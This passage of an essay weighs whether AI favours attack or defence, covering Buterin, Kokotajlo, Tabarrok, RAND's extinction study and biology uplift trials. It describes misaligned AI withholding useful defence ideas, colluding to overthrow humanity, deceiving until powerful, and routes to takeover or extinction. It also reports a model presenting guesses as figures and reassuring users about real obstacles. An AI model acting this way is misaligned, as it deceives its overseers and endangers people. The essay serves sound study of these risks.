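| $10,000 | 200 | 5 | about 5 |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| $400 | 5,000 | 125 | about 63 |
| $250 | 8,000 | 200 | 40 |
| $200 | 10,000 | 250 | 0 |
| $100 | 10,000, with $1 million left over | 500 | 0 |

Socher is right about the bottom of the table. But as the price falls towards that point, the number of openings the attacker can use first rises from about 5 to about 63, even though the defender has 40 times as much money. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall when both sides spend more, but here the falling price causes it, and neither side's budget has to grow.

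The result also depends on the openings being finite, known and fixable. If programmers added 10,000 new flaws a year, the defender would have to spend the $1 million every year. For viruses, Socher cites an estimate of about 40,000 viable variations, but he got it from an AI research tool, which is weak evidence for such an important claim. Even if the estimate is correct, defenders would need 40,000 countermeasures, or a few that each worked against many viruses.

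The defender also has to find the openings. Socher's formula assumes that every payment deals with a new one. If random searches can turn up the same opening twice, 10,000 searches will find only about 6,300 different openings. Finding all 10,000 would take about 98,000 searches on average, or $9.8 million at $100 each, and the defender would have no way to tell when it had finished. Buterin hopes AI will write code together with a mathematical proof that the code has certain properties. Such proofs would avoid this problem by ruling out whole classes of flaw.

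The most serious difficulty is that AI may make openings cheap to find without making them cheap to close. Suppose half of the original $10,000 pays for finding the opening and half for physical work, such as replacing a machine or making and delivering a vaccine. If AI makes the search free, the defender still pays $50 million for full cover, while the attacker searches for nothing and has no openings to close. Socher concedes that his argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot.

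Software comes closest to meeting his conditions, because an AI that finds a flaw can often write the repair as well. Human bodies are much harder to repair. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, called people a "legacy piece of technology" that nobody can simply rewrite when a machine finds a weakness. Buterin replied that people can put machines between themselves and the danger. An air filter, for example, can protect people from germs that nobody has identified.

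### Whether strength in one field makes up for weakness in another

Software could become secure while biology does not. Wiblin put to Buterin a version of the single domain theorem, which he credited to the computer scientist Wei Dai. In this version, AI will probably speed up research in every direction, which makes it more likely that at least one will favour the attacker.

Buterin answered that one field favouring offence is not a failure by itself, because fields that favour defence can compensate. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it is not clear warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago. Nuclear weapons fit his argument poorly, because no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and better defences in other fields have not changed that. Countries have instead relied on the threat of retaliation and the scarcity of fissile material.

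Strong defence in one field does help if the attack has to pass through that field. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of designing a pathogen that works but must break into a laboratory's computers to have it made. If good security leaves it a 5% chance of breaking in, the plan has only a 4.5% chance of success. Buterin makes this point when he says that fixing computer security would disable every disaster scenario that relies on an AI hacking something. A terrorist who already works in a laboratory would skip that step and keep the 90% chance. So compensation works better against a misaligned AI, which must somehow get access to physical things, than against people who already have that access.

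*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates biology as strongly offence-dominant at present and software as only moderately so, but calls these ratings speculative. If they are roughly right, biology is the field where defenders most need strong defences in other fields to compensate, but a human attacker could use biology without having to face those defences.

Buterin finds it very plausible that mature technology will be fairly favourable to defenders. But he thinks the transition could be rough, and he does not rule out having to slow down some kinds of research during it.

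### Who builds the defences

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* depends on people having at least one capable AI on their side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that nobody has one in the scenario's bad ending. The leading company wrongly believes its AI is loyal, and Kokotajlo imagines the company buying, merging with or crushing its competitors. The second-strongest AI would then also be misaligned, or part of the same group.

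Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, argues that if all the best AI systems are allied against people, the defensive technology will come from the systems it is supposed to stop. Those systems could fail to invent the defences that matter, or make bad ones.

Tom Davidson replied that an AI that held back good ideas for defence would run some risk of giving itself away. Suppose a company's staff want good defences because they do not want to die. They could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it to stop holding back.

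Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would be clear enough for people to act on. He compares the AI to OpenAI. Outsiders could list ten reforms that would stop the company from gaining unaccountable power, and it would probably be doing none of them, but few people would treat this as proof of bad intentions. Similarly, an AI could run many showy defence projects and leave out the ones that would be effective against the AI itself.

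Lukas Finnveden objected to the comparison, because a company has far more power over its AI than the public has over a company. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time.

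Davidson's test also gets harder to use as AI improves, since the experts have to think of the missing idea themselves. It should work best for defences that people already understand, such as air filters, because an AI could hardly convince its developers that it hadn't thought of them. That is a reason to build such defences now, while people can still judge them without help.

If several companies had powerful AI systems and all the systems were misaligned, people might still be able to play them off against one another. Finnveden thinks the systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with people and inform on the rest. He says people have courts and contracts to back up their promises, while an AI planning a coup has shown its partners that it breaks rules. Finnveden agrees that people should offer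 such deals but doubts that they would offer enough.

Buterin's programme shows what people could do to prepare, but their record so far gives little reason to assume that they will, even with friendly AI. In the same discussion the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged. He added that Covid had not led to massive investment in defences either. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that many basic protections against disease would need perhaps $5 billion of government money at most and still were not happening.

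Kokotajlo agrees with parts of Buterin's reply. He thinks a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and he accepts that good preparation could prevent a sudden, total victory. But he does not think preparation would win the war that followed. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. On protecting potential victims instead of stopping attackers, he notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all the time.

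He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario that showed who builds each defence and when. He expected the timing to be a problem. If nobody could build a trustworthy AI adviser until 2028, for example, the misaligned AI might already be undermining anyone who tried to build one. Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a defender can safely be. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too much, while Davidson thinks a lag of that length matters little if an attacker needs years to build up its physical strength.

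### Defences that invite attack

The Course Correct raises a different problem, which would remain even if friendly AI built every defence people asked for. It argues that speeding up defensive technology without asking who is in conflict with whom can make war more likely. Its example again uses the invented countries Countryland, Nationplace and Stateground.

Nationplace is mountainous, so attacking it costs Countryland three times what defending it costs, a ratio of 3:1. Countryland is so exposed that Nationplace can attack it for a sixth of what the defence costs, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, so the conflict as a whole favours attack and each country has a reason to strike first. Countryland then builds huge walls on both its borders, which raises the second ratio to 1:1 and the product to 3:1, so both countries now do better by defending.

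But the walls that make Countryland safe from one neighbour leave it very vulnerable to Stateground, on the other border. Stateground has the stockpiled pathogens, and the walls largely remove its fear that a disease would spread back. In the essay's hypothetical, the ratio for this second conflict is now 1:50. Averaging the two conflicts' ratios (with a geometric mean, which suits ratios) gives about 1:4.

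The numbers are invented, and according to the essay nobody knows the right way to combine several conflicts into one figure. Writers on nuclear strategy have long worried that missile defences can be destabilising, which supports the essay's general point. The essay concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy than on inventions. Countryland, for example, might have done better to ally with Stateground.

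The objection applies mainly to states. The essay accepts that in some conflicts, such as one with a lone bioterrorist, it is clear who the defender is, and a better defence is unlikely to provoke anyone. But a government that could protect only its own citizens from a disease would have less reason to fear using that disease as a weapon. If every country had the same protection, the weapon would be much less useful to anyone, which is a practical argument for the decentralised part of Buterin's programme.

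## The case that intelligence alone changes little

Buterin and his critics argue about whether defenders could keep up with a very capable AI. Other sceptics doubt that so much depends on intelligence. Some point to history, where huge technical advances have rarely let attackers win. Others point to what an attacker needs besides intelligence, such as workers, factories and electricity.

### Six centuries of war deaths

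The writer Maxwell Tabarrok made the historical case in a 2023 post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Tabarrok asks what people would have predicted back then if they had known that by 2020 a terrorist's phone would give access to more computing power than IBM had ever produced. Many would presumably have expected attackers to overrun every network. But when Tabarrok was writing, viruses and ransomware had never endangered a large share of the internet's economy, and no major country had gained a decisive lead. (His evidence stops before AI systems could do much of a hacker's work.)

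Tabarrok also uses a graph of worldwide deaths in war per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate jumps around from year to year but shows almost no trend over the whole period. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. He finds a similar pattern in biology, where reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

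Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that nobody is only an attacker. A country that invades another has to hold what it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attack easier would help each side attack but make it harder for each to defend itself, so it might not change their relative power much. He therefore expects AI to change the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, without giving small terrorist groups the means to destroy countries. He allows that AI could be an exception but thinks that claim needs a lot of evidence.

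The explanation fits states better than it fits the attackers Bostrom and Nielsen worry about. A doomsday cult has no conquests to hold, and its members may not care whether they survive.

The balance between attack and defence can shift while the level of damage stays steady, because people choose how much to put at risk. Businesses would not have moved so much of their trade online if they'd had no way to protect it. In the Second World War, it took teams of exceptional people to break Germany's Enigma cipher, while today anyone can download far stronger encryption for free. That was a large shift towards defence, and much of its effect was that people put more valuable things online.

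There may be a threshold that the genome figures don't show. Suppose a group has $100,000 and the cost of an attack falls a thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 million. The group still can't afford it, so nobody sees any change. Another tenfold fall would put the attack within reach. Until the cost falls that far, we would expect a long period without attacks whether or not such a threshold exists.

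Dwarkesh Patel objected that the 600-year graph of war deaths makes enormous spikes look modest because it uses a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase in the death rate. The rate swings between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, equivalent to between 82,000 and 8.2 million deaths a year in today's population. The long-run average may well recover after a spike, but only if enough people survive. The record also has a selection effect, because nobody could study it if humanity had gone extinct.

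### When a temporary advantage is enough

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, agrees that the lack of a trend in war deaths is interesting but doubts that deaths measure the balance between offence and defence. Strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead, because some theorists expect the number of states to fall when attack is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1%. That looks like a long trend in favour of conquest, although better transport and administration must explain part of it.

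O'Keefe's main reply is that an attacker needs an advantage only once. History has many examples of states that conquered or wiped out their neighbours. If the conqueror later loses its advantage and has to defend itself, the people it destroyed are no better off. An advantage that will soon disappear also gives its holder a reason to strike quickly. A misaligned AI would therefore need to stay ahead only long enough to seize power permanently, and the average over six centuries doesn't show whether it could.

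His other important reply concerns Tabarrok's mechanism, in which a state that invents a new weapon has a strong incentive to find a defence because it can expect its rivals to copy the weapon. An AI might not need a defence if the weapon works only on living things. O'Keefe's crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to live in sealed environments, and most would probably die, while the AI would lose little. The AI might also keep the weapon secret, or build it on science that people could not easily understand.

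But O'Keefe adds the condition that the AI no longer needs human labour to maintain it. An AI that still needs that labour shares people's weaknesses.

A reader of the post thought that wars between people were a poor guide, because the winner usually wants somewhere habitable afterwards, and suggested looking instead at what people did to buffalo or rainforests. O'Keefe accepted the point for the extreme case, but still thought the idea of a balance was useful for narrower questions, such as whether people could stop an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons.

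O'Keefe also replied that the worst wars had become deadlier since 1600, but this argument is weaker. Another reader pointed out that the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the British population but barely affected the share killed worldwide, because it involved only one country. The world wars stand out partly because so many countries fought at once. O'Keefe called this a good point, and later moved away from the argument after a different reader questioned whether such uneven data could show a trend.

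### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread over decades as those did. They think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they see AI as one more tool.

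On this view, a disaster requires two steps. First an AI's capabilities give it a great deal of power, and then people lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and rely on giving the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can reach and do. For example, engineers can give each system only the access its task needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

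They also doubt that an AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They think few real tasks are like chess, where computers beat people easily because fast calculation decides the game. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is chance. The second is that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, counts both predictions among the claims that evidence has already falsified or soon will. Persuasion matters more here, because an AI that cannot act physically would need people to act for it.

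They also argue that real-world constraints would slow AI down. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them.

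These limits probably slow down companies and governments, but they may slow attackers much less. A hospital has to satisfy a regulator and needs a system that works nearly every time, but a criminal can accept a tool that fails nine times in ten if the failures have few consequences. Slow adoption could also help attackers if they start using new AI systems while hospitals and power companies are still testing them.

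Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously. They think developers will never be able to train models to refuse all harmful requests, because a model often has no information about how its output will be used. A persuasive email might be for marketing or for fraud. They want the main defences to act at later stages of an attack, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails and checks on people who buy the materials for biological weapons. Buterin favours similar protections, so the two camps agree on a good deal of policy.

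Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about an AI with goals of its own. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so one that took its instructions too literally would fail early. One objection is that a deceptive AI would behave well until it had enough power. They reply that deception is an engineering problem and that developers have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system. Their reply is reasonable if inspection methods keep up with the systems. *AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis, so its arguments about power don't cover the institutions most likely to give an AI weapons.

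### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The research organisation RAND tested the physical argument directly in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, who led the work, describes in Scientific American how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute a hypothesis of their own. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. The team did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. The collapse of society did not count. They looked at three routes:

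| Route | What would stop it from killing everyone | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all farmland, and less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them | Could not tell whether it is likely, and could not rule it out |
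| Deliberate heating of the climate | The AI would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide it from international monitoring | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer thinks some people would survive and could rebuild the population, though he expects the attack to be cataclysmic.

The difficulty in using disease to cause human extinction is killing the last few survivors. The team thought engineered diseases could probably be made almost always fatal and could spread around the world quickly. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. A larger number might be too few if the survivors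 were scattered across the world and couldn't find each other, but the AI would still have to hunt people after the pandemic ended.

People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but the RAND team was concerned that a deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a potential falsification of its hypothesis, according to quotations in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. RAND found that extinction would be very hard to cause, but did not rule it out. It also found that none of the three routes could lead to extinction by accident.

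An attacker could also combine methods. According to the report, a disease would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even if nobody attacked it again.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The organisation asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. This is a fair point about what the study can rule out, but it is not evidence that a fourth method exists.

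Its other criticism is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had taken control could then cause extinction slowly, by any method it liked. But Germany had already invaded with a large army, and the bombing worked because the Dutch believed that more would follow. An AI would need some equally convincing threat. The example therefore supports the view that taking control requires much less killing than extinction does, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough to take control.

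### Power stations and chip factories

AI systems also depend on people, which is a problem for every route to extinction. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. People run the power stations and replace broken parts. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it from other engineers.

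The AI could perhaps work out how to do all this itself. But it could not be sure without practising, and people are more likely to notice an AI building chip factories than one lying about its goals. Without practice, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. AI Impacts thinks an AI with long-term goals would find that risk unacceptable. An AI without such goals might accept the risk, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

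*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records a similar argument, in which superintelligence arrives before AI systems are robust enough to maintain themselves, so if civilisation collapsed, some people would survive but the AI would not.

Without staff, an electricity grid would probably fail within weeks, while an AI's chips would wear out over years. If chips fail at random after an average of six years, about 37% still work after six years and about 4% after twenty. An AI that started with a million chips would therefore have about 36,000 working after twenty years, provided it could power them. It would need only a tiny part of the old electricity supply, because the rest of the world's demand would be gone.

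For this reason, some people think the AI would need much less than a complete economy. They imagine a few surviving computers with solar panels and a few robots that scavenge parts and build more robots. Others reply that the robots would break down within weeks or months, because their spare parts come from the industry that has just disappeared. The AI would also have to weigh the danger of acting too early against the danger that people might shut it down or build a rival while it waited.

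### How far robots would change this

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that would end AI's dependence on people: a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without them. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the timing with the journalist Timothy B. Lee and says it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening in the next 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

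Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their lack of intelligence, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has an enormous number of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal itself. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless for most purposes. Six years earlier, Lee visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well. It has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

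Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, assuming no robots wear out. If output triples every year, the total passes those marks in the tenth and twelfth years. A superintelligent AI might speed up production, but it would still have to build the factories.

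Robots would also need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a strong reason to train AI to do these jobs, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. By the time an AI tried to do without people, its owners might already have taught it most of what it needed. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps with the help of biology. Lee doubts that this would happen quickly.

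An AI may not need to be completely independent of people. Lee accepts that, a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, an AI might be able to run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did the physical work it told them to do. He hopes that nobody would put up with this. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to do the work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone would have to be on site wherever a robot got stuck, such as at a mine in Chile.

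### Catastrophe without extinction

RAND set itself a very demanding test, and most catastrophes would fail it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human control. They argue that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these outcomes, because each needs its own account of why people could not recover. The same care applies in the other direction. Evidence that extinction is hard does not show that collapse is hard, or that an attacker would struggle to kill millions. The figures below assume a world population of 8.2 billion:

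| Share of people killed | Deaths | Survivors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | almost 8.2 billion | A very bad year on Tabarrok's graph of war deaths |
| 15% | 1.2 billion | 7 billion | Enough to count as devastation for Bostrom |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | Within the range for the Black Death in Europe |
| 99.99% | almost 8.2 billion | 820,000 | Not extinction by RAND's test |

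Most of the reasons RAND gives for doubting extinction apply only near the bottom of this table. Remote islands and isolated villages make it hard to kill everyone, but they do little to protect people in large cities. And an attacker that aimed only to make society collapse would not have to carry on afterwards.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates that a pandemic an AI caused deliberately would cost $100 trillion to $140 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The estimate assumes a death rate like that of the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans. The cost seems low for an event that would kill billions of people, many of whom would otherwise have worked for decades.

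An AI's dependence on people protects humanity less well against catastrophe than against extinction. If Lee is right that an AI would need tens of millions of workers, it would have a strong reason to keep them and the people who grew their food alive, but together they might be only about 1% of the people alive today. However, a disease that killed billions would probably also kill the engineers the AI relied on, or stop them from going to work, so releasing one would be a large risk for an AI that was still dependent. That risk would shrink as robots took over essential jobs, long before they could do all of them.

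People who use AI as a weapon do not face this restraint in the same way. Most would want electricity and food afterwards, but a group that wanted everyone to die would not need power stations to keep running once it had released a pathogen.

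## How far AI lowers the cost of a biological attack

A group that wanted everyone to die would first have to make the pathogen. If knowledge is the main thing stopping such groups, an AI system that supplied it would greatly reduce the startup cost. (Whether anyone could stop the pathogen once it was spreading is a separate question.)

Some of this knowledge can be written down, and people can easily get it from AI systems. Biologists also rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, such as how to recognise when cells in a dish look unhealthy. It is much less clear that a person can learn this from a chatbot.

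### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the money and determination that most would-be attackers lack, and its biological weapons still failed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes it as the only group until then to have tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. There are so few cases to study that NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point for judging the risk of bioterrorism. The main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with important members of the cult, including some on death row.

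In the early 1990s Aum's scientists produced batches of a biological agent and released them in Tokyo. According to OODA Loop, their sprayers kept clogging, and they did not know that the material was harmless anyway. They switched to chemical weapons, which they found easier, and killed 12 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

One reading is that Aum lacked facts. Anyone who knew the subject well, or a good AI system that didn't refuse to answer, could have told the cult's scientists that their material was harmless. On this reading, AI would have made Aum far more dangerous, because the cult already had everything else it needed.

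The other explanation is that Aum lacked hands-on skill and good organisation. Even with the right material, its scientists would have had to handle it safely and get their equipment to work. They released the material they did have without finding out that it was harmless. A well-run laboratory tests its work and expects junior staff to report failures, which is difficult in a cult whose members obey a leader who has predicted the apocalypse.

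Poor organisation can't fully explain Aum's failure with biological weapons, because the same cult made a chemical weapon that killed people, so something about biology was harder for it. The harmless material is good evidence that Aum lacked at least one important fact, but correcting that mistake might only have exposed another. An AI adviser could help with that one too, since people can ask it about each new problem, which they can't do with a textbook. Whether that would be enough depends on how much AI helps people working in a laboratory.

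### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves people's performance at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

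The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory, to complete five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
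| What forecasters had expected for those tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The number of people who completed the core tasks differed by one between the groups, which could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

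The other outcomes are more favourable to AI. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, although the difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

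Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Some participants therefore failed because they had bad information, as Aum's scientists may have done, so the trial is weaker support than it first appears for the view that hands-on skill is the obstacle. The analysis also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. That removes one of the obstacles in the trial, but it would take another trial to find out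 how many more novices would succeed.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

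The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. None of the six other developers on the institute's list had run such a trial. A trial like this can show that AI helps people write a better plan, but not that they could carry it out.

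None of these trials tested everything needed to prepare an attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real group would have to pay for a laboratory and materials, keep the work secret and hold the project together, possibly for years. AI could help with the planning, but the group would still need money and somewhere to work.

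### Who gains most

Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, thinks researchers have focused too much on novices. In an interview with Wiblin in January 2026, he argued that AI most helps people of intermediate ability, such as someone with a PhD in a relevant field or a moderately capable group. Novices tend to fail even with help, and the most capable groups can manage without it. He compares this to programming, where AI tools help experienced engineers far more than they help beginners.

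An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by nine, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| Trained biologist | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| Team of leading specialists | 95% | 99.4% | 4.4 |

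The trained biologist gains by far the most. But there are many more novices, and if more than about 60 of them attempted an attack for every trained biologist who did, they would account for more of the extra successes. Moulange could therefore be right about who gains most individually even if novices add more to the total risk.

Who gains most from AI also depends on the difficulty of the task. Wiblin suggested that for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to success for AI to make a difference. For the simplest attacks, novices might gain most.

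Moulange's evidence comes partly from Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, which tested three models that are now old. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the biologists little help, Claude 4 Opus gave them meaningful help, and with Claude 4.5 Opus they came close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance.

Moulange also cites the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people and AI models try to work out why an experiment has gone wrong, often with a photograph. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialities, and teams of experts scored about 40%. The best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. Moulange thinks these results disprove the claim that AI could never overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge, though he accepts that the test does not cover physical skills such as holding a pipette.

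Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on this test, yet those models did not significantly improve performance on the core tasks. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a novice can use the model well. It may be a better sign of how useful the model is to a trained biologist, who knows which questions to ask.

Anthropic's newer tests support that explanation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes made errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. People who knew the subject tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. The biology experts who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

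Anthropic also had five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, spend 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. This suggests that AI can close much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist. However, there were only five teams, and Anthropic does not mention a comparison group without AI.

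Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In a biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. AI seems to save trained people a lot of time, although the plans they produce with it are still unlikely to work.

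Part of the difficulty for an attacker is deciding what to do next in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well AI agents could choose the next step when given the records from 20 points in real research projects. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it. Unlike an experienced biologist, a novice usually could not supply such hints. The scores are an imperfect measure because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one.

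The pattern also appears in ordinary science. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory (covered in Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

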